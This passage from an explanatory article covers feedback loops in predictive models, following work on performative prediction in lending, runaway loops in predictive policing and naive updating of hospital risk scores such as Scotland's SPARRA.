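The theorem makes two further assumptions that matter for a real lender. The first is that the distribution map has no memory, so the same model produces the same data whenever the lender deploys it. This fails if a borrower's default last year still harms their credit record this year, although later researchers have extended the theory to such cases. The second is that the lender has unlimited data. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining gets close to the stable point if εβ / γ is below one half, but their proof requires a number of records that grows exponentially with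 the number of features.

When retraining settles, a second theorem shows that the weights at the stable point are at most 2Lε / γ from the optimal weights, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the data change. If applicants react weakly (small ε) and the loss is sharply curved (large γ), a lender that retrains therefore ends up close to the optimum. If applicants react strongly, the limit may be too loose to be useful.

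Finding the optimum itself takes much more information. A lender can check whether a model is stable by deploying it and retraining once. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to confirm a model is optimal, the lender has to know how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce. Jessica (2021), in *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, pointed out that the 2020 paper does not address when estimating people's reactions is worthwhile. The second theorem offers some guidance, but only to a lender that already has an idea of ε.

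### Loans that never enter the record

All these results assume that the lender sees every applicant's outcome, but real lenders have only selective labels, meaning they don't see whether the people they reject would have repaid. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo show that this can make retraining fail even when nobody reacts to the model.

The example has two groups of applicants. Group 1 is 90 per cent of the population and has the feature x = −1. Group 2 is the other 10 per cent and has x = 1. Everyone in both groups would repay. The lender's model has one weight, θ, which ranges from 0 to a maximum B. The model gives each applicant the score θx and converts it to a probability of repayment. The lender accepts anyone with a probability of at least 50 per cent.

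With any positive θ, group 2 gets a positive score and group 1 a negative one. The lender accepts only group 2, and all of them repay. Retraining on these loans pushes the predicted probability of repayment for x = 1 as high as possible, so the next model has θ = B. If B is 5, this model gives group 2 a 99.3 per cent chance of repaying and group 1 a 0.7 per cent chance. Its predictions are almost perfectly accurate for the loans the lender has made.

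If the lender could see all the outcomes, it would choose θ = 0, since any positive weight lowers the forecast for the nine-tenths of applicants in group 1. With a weight of zero, everyone's forecast is 50 per cent, which is just enough for acceptance. Retraining on accepted loans therefore ends up a distance B from the right model, the furthest the range allows. This result depends on the starting point, because a lender that began with θ exactly zero would accept everybody, see every outcome and stay at zero.

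The example is deliberately extreme. Its model has no constant term, so it cannot represent the fact that everybody repays, and a more flexible model might avoid the error. The example proves that data on accepted loans do not always prevent a large error, but not that typical lenders make one.

### Assuming the worst about unseen loans

Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender use real outcomes for the people it accepted and a pessimistic estimate for those it rejected. Suppose the lender knows that a rejected applicant's chance of repaying is between l and u. The expected loss on that applicant is linear in this chance, so it is highest at l or u. The method replaces the higher of these two losses with a smooth formula that is always slightly above it, because a smooth loss is easier to minimise and keeps its curvature. The lender then trains on the combined loss, deploys the model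 and repeats the process.

They prove a limit on the damage from the missing outcomes. For one retraining, the distance between the robust model and the model that a fully informed lender would fit is at most proportional to

(1/γ) × average of (u − l) over all applicants, counting accepted ones as zero

The gap is therefore small if the lender rejects few people, or knows the repayment chances of those it rejects fairly precisely. Let κ be the largest gap that can arise in one retraining, and let η = εβ / γ. If η is below 1, repeated robust retraining eventually keeps the model within about κ / (1 − η) of the true stable point. With κ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, that distance is 0.2. The robust models may keep changing within this distance.

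The two-group example shows how the limits affect the lender's decisions, although the paper does not apply its method there. If the lender knows nothing about group 1 and uses limits of 0 and 1, minimising the combined loss gives θ ≈ 0.105. This is much closer to the right answer than B, but the model still predicts only a 47 per cent chance of repayment for group 1, so the lender rejects all of them, which is the wrong decision for 90 per cent of applicants. If the lender knows that at least 70 per cent of group 1 would repay, the method gives θ = 0 and the lender accepts everyone.

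To get useful limits, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. A constant, L, limits how much two applicants' repayment probabilities can differ per unit of distance between their features. Suppose L is 0.15 and a rejected applicant is one unit away from accepted applicants who repay 55 per cent of the time. The rejected applicant's chance of repaying must then be between 40 and 70 per cent. If other accepted applicants two units away repay 80 per cent of the time, the lower limit rises to 50 per cent. As successive models accept different people, the lender can compare rejected applicants with a wider range of past borrowers. The limits for a given applicant can then tighten but never widen, as long as the model doesn't change the repayment chances of people with the same features.

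The lender cannot estimate L from accepted loans alone, because repayment might change gradually across the accepted range and then drop sharply just below the cut-off. The lender's records would look the same with or without that drop. An expert might supply a cautious value for L, or the lender could estimate it by accepting some applicants at random.

### A test with credit scores

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants, using credit scores and repayment rates from a data set that the US Federal Reserve published in 2007. Each round had 100,000 applicants, each described by a credit score from 0 to 100 and by race, either Black or white. The lender accepted applicants with a predicted repayment chance of at least 50 per cent, and was penalised if the model's average scores for the two racial groups differed.

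Each prediction changed the applicant's credit score by 50 × (true repayment chance − 0.5) × predicted repayment chance. An applicant with a true chance of 90 per cent and a predicted chance of 80 per cent gained 16 points, while one with a true chance of 30 per cent and a predicted chance of 60 per cent lost 6. The simulation ran for 400 retrainings, and the researchers repeated it with ten random seeds. As a benchmark, they trained another model on every outcome.

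The average gap between the upper and lower limits for rejected applicants soon fell to about 0.1 and finished at 0.08, with the limits averaging 0.16 and 0.24. The robust model finished 0.212 from the fully informed stable point, closer than any alternative, and nearly matched the benchmark's loss. Training on accepted loans alone left the model further away, and adding accepted loans from earlier rounds made almost no difference, presumably because those rounds had left out mostly the same people.

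The method was not very sensitive to a wrong value of L. The distance rose to 0.282 when the researchers set L 50 per cent too high and fell to 0.159 when they set it 50 per cent too low, although with the low value the limits might have excluded the truth for some applicants. The loss was 0.336 in every case. The researchers also estimated L from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants and got 0.287 instead of the true 0.15, which increased the distance to 0.363 but raised the loss by only 0.001.

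The stable loss offers only limited reassurance, because quite different models can have almost the same loss. When the effects on credit scores were stronger, one of the rival methods matched the benchmark's loss even though its weights stayed further from the benchmark's. The rejected applicants in this population were mostly poor risks, with an average repayment chance of at most about 24 per cent. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method would find a large group of good borrowers whom the lender had wrongly excluded, as in the two-group example.

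### What the simulations leave out

Both lending experiments start with records of real people, but the researchers chose how those people react. Neither experiment tracks an actual lender through successive models. A sceptic could fairly object that the results follow from the researchers' own assumptions.

The objection does not apply to selective labels, which do not depend on any theory of behaviour, because a loan that the bank refused has no repayment history with that bank. The theorems are also proven, so they hold wherever their conditions do. Neither paper measures how large ε is for real borrowers, which remains an open question. A lender could begin to measure it if it had kept each model's scores, the terms it offered as a result, and applicants' features before and after each change of model. Even then, it would have to separate reactions to the model from other changes in people's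 finances.

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Performative Learning Theory* with much richer data from a different field, a 2 per cent sample of German employment records from 1975 to 2017 with more than 60 million rows. Employment offices in many countries predict which job seekers will stay unemployed for a long time and offer training to those at high risk. If the training works, the prediction changes the outcome. The researchers present their calculations only as an illustration, because a real application would need records of past predictions, which are usually unavailable.

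### The more a model changes, the less it can learn

Rodemann and colleagues study how well a model works on new people after an organisation retrains it on a sample the model has already influenced. A bank might try out a model in one city, then use it across the country. The researchers prove an upper limit on the extra error, which rises with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions, so helping more people weakens the guarantee about everyone else. A larger sample alone can't bring the limit to zero, because the share of changed people must also fall towards zero. If reactions are strong enough, the limit also grows exponentially with the number of retrainings.

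The first illustration uses 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Fourteen days later, at least one feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3 per cent. The calculation treats every change as a reaction to a prediction, though this cannot be confirmed from the records. With 95 per cent confidence, it limits the gap between the model's error on the retraining data and its error on the wider population to 0.30, measured as logistic loss. Of this, 0.01 comes from the limited sample size and 0.29 from the 3 per cent whose features changed. The guarantee is weak, since a model that gives everybody a 50 per cent chance has a loss of 0.69.

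The second illustration used 41,585 job seekers and simulated the training programme. The researchers assigned between 1 and 50 per cent of them to training, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and assumed that everyone who received it found work. The limit on the error rose as the programme grew.

The actual error may not rise even when its upper limit does, because the limit has to cover the worst case, in which people in the sample behave as the model predicts while everybody else does the opposite. In that case, a pilot would appear to confirm a model that fails when the organisation extends it. Most reactions are probably less extreme, and the real loss of accuracy could be much smaller than 0.30.

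Rodemann and colleagues also find that the first model, trained before any predictions had influenced the sample, has the tightest guarantee. They recommend using it for new people, and using the later data to estimate how many people react. This is consistent with the earlier theorem, in which retraining leads to a stable point, because the two results concern different data. Perdomo and colleagues assume that each retraining uses fresh data from the whole population that the model affects, whereas Rodemann and colleagues consider an organisation that keeps retraining on the same group and then applies the model to people outside it. A bank that retrains on its existing customers to judge new applicants is closer to the second case.

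## Predictive policing and crimes found where police are sent

A lender can't observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Police have a milder version of this selective-labels problem, because residents can report crimes from anywhere in a city, even though officers discover offences only where they patrol. When a force trains a forecasting model on its own records and then patrols where the model predicts crime, the share of those records that comes from patrols rather than residents largely determines whether the patrols can produce data that appears to confirm the forecasts.

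### How a street gets onto the patrol map

Some systems forecast who will commit crimes, but the best-studied feedback loops come from systems that forecast where crimes will happen. The best-known product, PredPol, divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and uses only the time, place and type of past incidents. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, gives the published formula for the expected number of crimes per day in a box:

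forecast = μ + the sum, over past incidents in the box, of kω × exp(−ωt)

The background rate, μ, is constant for each box. Every incident raises the forecast for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Here t is the number of days since the incident, k is the expected number of further crimes the incident sets off, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades. With k = 0.3 and ω = 0.2, a burglary adds 0.06 crimes per day to the forecast at first and about 0.015 a week later. The boxes with the highest forecasts go on the officers' map. In the large American jurisdiction that Jabri studied, each district had 24 of these boxes per shift, and officers patrolled them between calls.

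The formula gives an incident the same weight however the police learned of it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers observe on patrol. Victims usually report burglaries, but officers usually discover drug possession by stopping people, so extra patrols can raise a street's count of drug offences even if drug use there has not increased.

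### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined what would happen if a police force used PredPol's published algorithm to look for drug crime in Oakland, California. To measure drug use without police data, they estimated the number of drug users in each part of the city by combining a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with answers to a 2011 national health survey.

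By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly and varied mainly with population density. But in 2010, the mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and noted which squares of the city it flagged. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across all three groups. At this stage the algorithm was only reproducing a pattern already in the records, with no feedback involved.

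To add the feedback loop, they assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime in any square the algorithm sent them to, and added those crimes to the data used for later forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rate in flagged squares and the rate elsewhere kept widening, compared with a run without the added crimes.

The 20 per cent figure is an assumption, and no officer acted on these forecasts. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that did its own review of PredPol, makes the same point about the study. National survey rates may also not fit Oakland exactly, and arrests for selling drugs could be concentrated in different places from drug use. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain a 200-fold difference. The evidence that the records were skewed is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how fast a feedback loop would make them worse.

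### Two neighbourhoods and an urn

Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with a simple model. A force has one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded incident in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The force aims to give each neighbourhood a share of patrols equal to its share of crime.

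Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. B should then get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 per cent. In the table, the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour. To keep the arithmetic short, the urn is updated only once every 1,000 patrols, and discoveries exactly match their average.

| Patrols so far | Balls for A | Balls for B | Share of next patrols sent to B |
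|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 105 | 51.2% |
| 2,000 | 148.8 | 161.3 | 52.0% |
| 3,000 | 196.8 | 218.6 | 52.6% |
| 4,000 | 244.1 | 276.5 | 53.1% |

B's share passes the right figure during the third round and keeps rising, because each visit to B finds slightly more crime and the officer also goes there more often. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ at all, the neighbourhood with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. If the rates are equal, B's share settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

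The theorem describes the limit, which may take a long time to approach. At rates of 10 and 11 per cent, it would take more than a million patrols on this average path for B's share to reach two-thirds, because each new ball changes the shares less as the urn fills up. Real forecasting software discards or discounts old data, which keeps the urn small and speeds up the process.

Ensign and colleagues simulated this forgetting with the Oakland data by giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls, and the area with the second most started with 379. Estimated drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area came to receive nearly all patrols.

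### How residents' reports dampen the loop

Residents' reports arrive wherever the officer happens to be, so they act like the stable signal in the watch-time model. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight w and reported incidents a weight 1 − w. Let d be a neighbourhood's discovery rate and r its reporting rate, and let B be the neighbourhood with more crime. The result depends on the ratio

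q = (1 − w)(r_A + r_B) / [w(d_B − d_A)]

which is large when reports dominate the data or the two discovery rates are close. If a is A's share of all reports, A's share of patrols settles at

(1 + q)/2 − √[((1 + q)/2)² − aq]

The next table applies this formula to two pairs of neighbourhoods, assuming that both discoveries and reports follow the true crime rates.

| Weight on discovered incidents, w | B's share, rates of 10% and 11% | B's share, rates of 10% and 20% |
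|---|---|---|
| 0 (reports only) | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| 0.5 | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| 0.9 | 62.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 (discoveries only) | 100% | 100% |

Giving reports any weight prevents the complete runaway, but B still gets more than its share whenever discoveries also have weight. With equal weights the excess is fairly small. For the two busiest Oakland areas, the formula assigns 59.9 per cent of patrols to the first, when the correct share is 56.7 per cent. Ensign and colleagues suspect that even this estimate is optimistic, because they assumed that reporting matches true crime and that police presence does not affect it.

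### Discarding discoveries on purpose

One correction is to keep each discovered crime in the data with a probability equal to the chance that the officer would have gone to the other neighbourhood. For example, if 10 per cent of patrols in A and 11 per cent of patrols in B discover a crime, a force that sends 900 patrols to A and 100 to B will discover about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. Keeping a random 10 per cent of the records from A and 90 per cent of those from B leaves about 9 and 9.9, which restores the true ratio of 10 to 11.

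The method works because the chance of a visit cancels out. If A gets a share x of patrols, A's new records are proportional to x × (1 − x) × A's crime rate, and B's to (1 − x) × x × B's crime rate. A force could instead keep every record and give less weight to those from places it visits often, much as statisticians correct audit samples using known selection probabilities. The advantage of discarding records is that a force can do it before the data reach a commercial product, without access to the product's code. But in this example it throws away four-fifths of the discoveries. The force does not filter residents' reports, because patrols did not produce them.

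Ensign and colleagues tested this correction on PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated one-year runs, retraining daily on the previous 180 days of data. Without it, the forecasts varied wildly from run to run and did not converge on the right shares, even when the data included many reports. With it, they fluctuated around the right shares but were still very noisy.

The simulation chose each day's destination at random, with probabilities proportional to the forecasts. A force that patrols only the top boxes on a list gives the others no chance of a visit, and reweighting cannot recover crimes that nobody was there to see. To correct for this, the force would have to send some patrols to other boxes at random.

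The correction also works only if officers discover the same fraction of crime everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates such systems in Baltimore, acknowledges that detection may depend on predicted risk as well as the number of officers. An officer who expects to find crime on a street may search harder there, and filtering records by the chance of a police visit would not remove that effect.

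### Victims who do not call

A simpler remedy is to leave discovered crimes out of the data. PredPol has said it does not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests to make predictions. Azavea, which created the rival product HunchLab, said it relied on victims' reports of property and violent crime. If these statements are accurate, the loop that Lum and Isaac simulated using drug crimes does not describe how customers used the products. Victims' reports may still not measure crime accurately.

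In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) built a simulation that included no crimes discovered by police. They used a survey that asked about 10,000 residents of Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who reported ranged from 13 to 33 per cent across the city's 19 districts. They generated six years of artificial crimes to match the survey, removed the unreported ones, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the rest. Each day the model selected the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest crime forecasts.

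The district of Usaquén had the highest victimisation rate in the survey and the lowest reporting rate. The model selected only about a fifth as many squares there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported, it selected 26 per cent too many. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district where few victims reported, had to have 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy to be selected. When Akpinar and colleagues trained the model on all crimes, including unreported ones, it selected about the right number of squares in every district. A simple moving average trained only on reports gave similar distortions, so they came from the data rather than from one particular algorithm.

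A city that knew each district's crime reporting rate could divide the district's forecasts by that rate. Akpinar and colleagues tried this and found that it brought the number of squares selected in each district closer to the truth, but often selected the wrong squares. When only one crime in seven is reported to the police, chance strongly affects which square appears worst, and scaling up a whole district cannot restore the crimes missing from a particular square.

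In this simulation, patrols don't affect crime or reporting, so there is no feedback loop and the distortion is a constant measurement error. In a real city, the error could grow or shrink, depending on whether patrols make residents more or less willing to call the police.

Reporting rates vary with the race of the offender and victim, though not always in the way critics of these systems might expect. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research by Xie and Lauritsen in which 44 per cent of assaults by black offenders on black victims were reported, against 25 to 33 per cent for other combinations. Police also choose which complaints to record. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites evidence from Kensington that police tended to accept middle-class complaints and reject those from white working-class residents,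 while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

### The Los Angeles trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) is the main experimental reply to the critics. It uses data from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day an algorithm and a human analyst separately chose 20 boxes to patrol, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The officers did not know that some maps came from an algorithm. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

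Black, Latino and white people made up similar proportions of those arrested on the algorithm's days and on the other days. Total arrests in each division also hardly differed. Inside the boxes, however, police made nearly twice as many arrests on the algorithm's days.

| Division | Arrests in analyst's boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
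|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm's better choice of boxes, which had two to three times as many recorded crimes as the analysts' boxes. Arrests per crime were therefore about the same or lower. This explanation is reasonable, but the crime counts covered all types of offence. If officers discovered some of those crimes themselves, extra patrolling would have raised both arrests and recorded crimes, and arrests per crime would not show the effect.

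The similar totals for whole divisions are weak evidence about what happened in the boxes, because only about 6 per cent of arrests on the algorithm's days took place there. Too few arrests took place inside the boxes to rule out a moderate change in who was arrested. In Southwest, for example, black people accounted for 70 per cent of arrests in the analysts' boxes and 76 per cent in the algorithm's, a difference that chance could easily produce.

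In the divisions where the trial ran, replacing an analyst with the algorithm caused no detectable change in the racial mix of arrests. Brantingham and colleagues accept that the trial could not establish whether the arrests were fair to begin with, since the analysts might have been sending officers to the wrong places too. They also warn that the result might not hold for a system trained on arrests or on offences that police have more discretion to pursue. Akpinar and colleagues note that the trial's researchers had ties to PredPol.

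The design was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Each division switched at random between days using the algorithm's maps and days using the analyst's, so a crime recorded on one of the algorithm's days became part of the history available to both the algorithm and the analyst the next morning. If the records had slowly become more skewed, the skew would have affected both sets of maps.

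### When patrols prevent the crimes they were sent for

Vendors also argue that patrols deter crime. Deterrence would make the feedback negative for offences that victims report, because a patrol that prevents burglaries reduces reports and so moves the box down the list. In Los Angeles, crime fell by 7.4 per cent on average with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent with the analysts'. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, lists the 7.4 per cent as a significant improvement over analysts, but Brantingham and colleagues state that the data were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better.

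Results from other cities vary. According to Akpinar and colleagues, a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of a reduction in crime, while one in Pittsburgh found that serious violent crime fell by 34 per cent in temporary hot spots and by 24 per cent in long-standing ones. Officers in Pittsburgh made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, so crimes discovered on patrol that led to arrest can have added very little to the records there.

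Jabri provides the best evidence on how patrols change the data in ordinary use. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its forecasts, which changed the boxes on the officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes that officers received before the change with similar boxes that they would have received afterward without it.

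Putting a box on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, or nearly 30 per cent, and the crime did not seem to move to adjacent areas. But calls about gunshots rose by 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, roughly doubling their usual rate. Officers may have heard shots and called them in, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby.

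Both effects matter for feedback because PredPol made its forecasts from gunshot calls as well as robberies, assaults and vehicle crimes. The same patrol could lower a box's next forecast through one kind of record and raise it through another. Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes go into the model. The fall was several times larger than the rise, so if the model counted all incidents equally, the overall feedback was probably negative.

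Jabri, unlike the Los Angeles trial, found that racial disparities widened. In and around the boxes, arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, with no matching fall for black people. There were also signs of more traffic incidents, with disproportionate arrests of black people. The forecasts did not use traffic offences as an input, so this harm would not show up as feedback in the model.

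Jabri had no data on where officers went and did not trace how the changed records altered later forecasts. Researchers have observed the effect of patrols on records in practice, but have shown the runaway loop only in theory and simulation. The Markup partly attributes this gap in evidence to vendors not releasing the raw data that an independent reviewer would need.

### Bans and new systems in 2025 and 2026

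Lawmakers have restricted forecasts about people more than forecasts about places. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover maps of likely burglaries. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, but the United States has no national ban. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026), a think tank overview, calls the results of predictive policing mixed but considers it promising if police confirm that it works and add safeguards.

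Some newer American systems select people for police to stop. In September 2026, Techdirt relayed a 404 Media report that Border Patrol units were analysing Americans' financial activity and passing the results to local police, who then pulled over drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If the outcomes of those searches become training data, the records will contain only crimes that police discovered, and the urn model produces runaway feedback under that condition.

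Britain is expanding its use of crime maps. In August 2025, the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* set out plans for a real-time map of England and Wales to predict where knife crime is likely, with prototypes due by April 2026 and full operation by 2030. The map would use data from police, councils and social services, including the behaviour of known offenders. In January 2026, the Home Office also announced £115 million for police AI of all kinds, according to *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall* (2026) by the Open Rights Group, which is campaigning for a ban on predictive policing. Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk profiling in June 2026, Computer Weekly reported.

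A simpler map, described in the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations* (2026), is already in use. It locates knife crime to within a tenth of a square kilometre, and the Home Office has shared it with 27 police forces. The forces will receive £26 million for patrols, cameras, facial recognition and knife arches (walk-through metal detectors) in the places it identifies. Police usually learn of a stabbing wherever it happens, but they usually find illegally carried knives by searching for them. If knives found at the arches count towards the next map, the places with arches will look more dangerous whether or not more people there carry knives. Forces could limit this by recording how each offence was discovered and excluding knives found in targeted searches from the map.

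## Hospital risk scores that change who gets treated

Preventive treatment makes patients appear to be at lower risk in their records, just as a patrol that prevents burglaries makes a street look safer in later crime records. A model retrained on these patient records can therefore underestimate the danger to patients whose doctors receive no warning.

When doctors withhold a scarce or burdensome treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients may do worse without it, which makes the prediction look right.

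### Scotland's score for emergency admission

SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) gives a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months as a percentage, as NHS Scotland's *What is SPARRA?* explains. Public Health Scotland calculates the scores every month for about 80 per cent of the population, and family doctors can look them up to decide who needs extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012, and its formula has not changed since.

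Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, built version 4 from health records from 2013 to 2018 for 4.8 million residents. They took each person's medical history up to each of three dates in 2016 and 2017, and checked whether the person had an emergency admission or died within a year of that date. Either happened in 9 per cent of cases.

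They then compared the two versions on people whose records they had kept out of training. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had an emergency gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Version 4 reached 0.799 and version 3 reached 0.781. The second measure is roughly the share of people with high scores who had an emergency, averaged over different cut-offs for "high". Guessing would give about 0.09. Version 4 reached 0.389 and version 3 reached 0.357. The 50,000 people whom version 4 ranked highest included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency than version 3's top 50,000, even though the differences on both measures look small.

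Doctors could see version 3's scores throughout the years that supplied these data. Version 3 was fitted to data from a period when earlier versions covered less than 30 per cent of the population, so it estimates roughly what happens to patients without a score. Version 4 estimates what happens to patients whose doctors can already see version 3's scores. The test data come from the same years, which favours version 4, because part of its accuracy may come from matching the results of care that version 3 prompted. Liley and colleagues attribute the improvement to more flexible methods and more detailed use of prescriptions and diagnoses. Those changes probably explain most of it, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of the care version 3 prompted.

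They also checked whether a model would become less accurate over time. One trained on data up to May 2014 was just as accurate when they used it, unchanged, to predict emergencies from May 2017. Because version 3 was in use throughout, this test could not show what would happen if doctors lost access to that version.

### How successful care hides a risk

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drug that makes emergency admission more likely. The first score is high for people who take the drug, so doctors take many of them off it, and fewer end up in hospital. A new model trained on the original prescriptions and the later outcomes will underestimate the drug's danger. If it replaces the first score, doctors lose the warning that had kept these patients safe. Similarly, a successful influenza vaccination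 campaign could make the disease look like a minor threat, which might suggest that nobody needs the vaccine.

Liley and colleagues call retraining "naive updating" when it makes no allowance for the old score's effects. An invented example shows how this can affect three successive versions of a score. Some patients have a 40 per cent chance of emergency admission. Extra care halves that chance, and doctors give it to anyone with a score above 30 per cent.

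| Version | Predicted risk | Extra care? | Risk in the new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| Second | 20% | No | 40% |
| Third | 40% | Yes | 20% |

Each version fits its training data perfectly but mispredicts risk in the period when doctors use it. The patients get extra care only under every other version, so their risk averages 30 per cent, whereas continuous care would keep it at 20 per cent. The same alternation occurred at the bank that offered debt counselling only after a forecast of mass default.

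In that example, care switches on and off at a threshold. Liley and colleagues analysed what happens when doctors respond gradually. They assume that a higher score always leads to more care, that more care lowers risk, and that each version of the model fits the newest data exactly and ignores older data. Under these assumptions, there is exactly one stable point, and successive scores alternate above and below it.

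As in the watch-time formula, the swings die out if the feedback strength, φ, is above −1 at the stable point. If φ is −1 or lower, the scores end up alternating between two values. If each percentage point of score leads to enough care to remove half a point of risk, φ is −0.5. A patient whose risk without care is 40 per cent then gets scores of 40, 20, 30, 25 and 27.5 from successive versions of the model, and the scores approach 26.7. At φ = −1, the scores would alternate between 40 and 0.

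Even a score that settles can lead to poor treatment decisions. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) describes a patient whose risk is 50 per cent without treatment and 10 per cent with it. If the amount of treatment is proportional to the score, the score might settle at about 30 per cent. The score is then accurate, because the patient gets moderate treatment and has a 30 per cent risk, but full treatment would have lowered that risk to 10 per cent.

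Effective care can also make a good model look worse than a poor one. In the threshold example, the first version's prediction of 40 per cent was exactly right for patients without extra care, but the recorded rate was 20 per cent, so the prediction appeared to be wrong by 20 points. A cruder model that predicted 32 per cent for the same patients would have led to the same care and appeared to be wrong by only 12 points. Liley and colleagues prove that a better fitting method can lead to worse measured performance, and warn that an organisation might therefore reject a better risk score.

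### How large the effect is in Scotland

No one appears to have measured the size of the effect on SPARRA. Liley and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that they cannot assess how the health system behaves without version 3, because its scores are widely available to Scottish doctors. They inferred the problem from what their training data represented, not from finding patients whom version 4 had failed.

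The effect depends on how often doctors act on the scores and how well their actions work. *Adoption Strategies and Workarounds in the Evolution of Information Infrastructures*, a study of the summaries that Scottish doctors share with emergency services and other providers, found that some family doctors used SPARRA to choose which patients needed a summary. A few found the scores restrictive because they are based mainly on hospital data. *Emergency admission Predictive RIsk Stratification Models* (Kingston, Snooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the impact of this kind of tool in general as poorly understood.

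Liley and colleagues assume, for another purpose, that 20 per cent of emergency admissions are avoidable, which gives a rough idea of the possible scale. If doctors prevented every avoidable admission among patients with a true risk of 50 per cent, the recorded rate would be 40 per cent. With a response of that size, φ would be about −0.2, and naive updating would settle within a few versions instead of swinging back and forth.

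But this is an average. Doctors can remove some risk factors, such as a dangerous prescription, almost entirely, and the next version would be most wrong about those. The error could also vary between places. Liley and colleagues note that people in deprived areas miss more appointments with their family doctors. If warnings therefore do less good there, recorded risk will fall further in richer areas, and a new version will underestimate risk most for patients whose care has been working.

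### Showing doctors the higher score

Ideally, doctors would look at a patient's version 3 score and act on it, then look at the version 4 score and act again. They would then be using version 4 under the conditions in which it was accurate. Liley and colleagues consider this procedure impractical and propose showing doctors only the higher of the two scores. In the threshold example, doctors would see 40 per cent for a patient with scores of 40 and 20 per cent, and the patient would keep the extra care.

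Taking the higher of the two scores lowers the AUC and worsens calibration, meaning that predicted risks match observed rates less closely. Liley and colleagues call the loss mild and show it in graphs without quantifying it. Some loss of calibration is expected, because each score is sometimes too high by chance, and choosing the higher one makes those errors more likely to be used.

The rule has other weaknesses. If a new medicine cut a patient's risk from 40 to 20 per cent, whether or not the patient got extra care, version 4 would correctly predict 20 per cent but the doctor would still see 40. The agency would also have to keep version 3 running indefinitely. A version 5 trained on patients who were still getting extra care would again predict 20 per cent. If the agency then retired version 3 and used the higher of the two newest scores, the warning would disappear.

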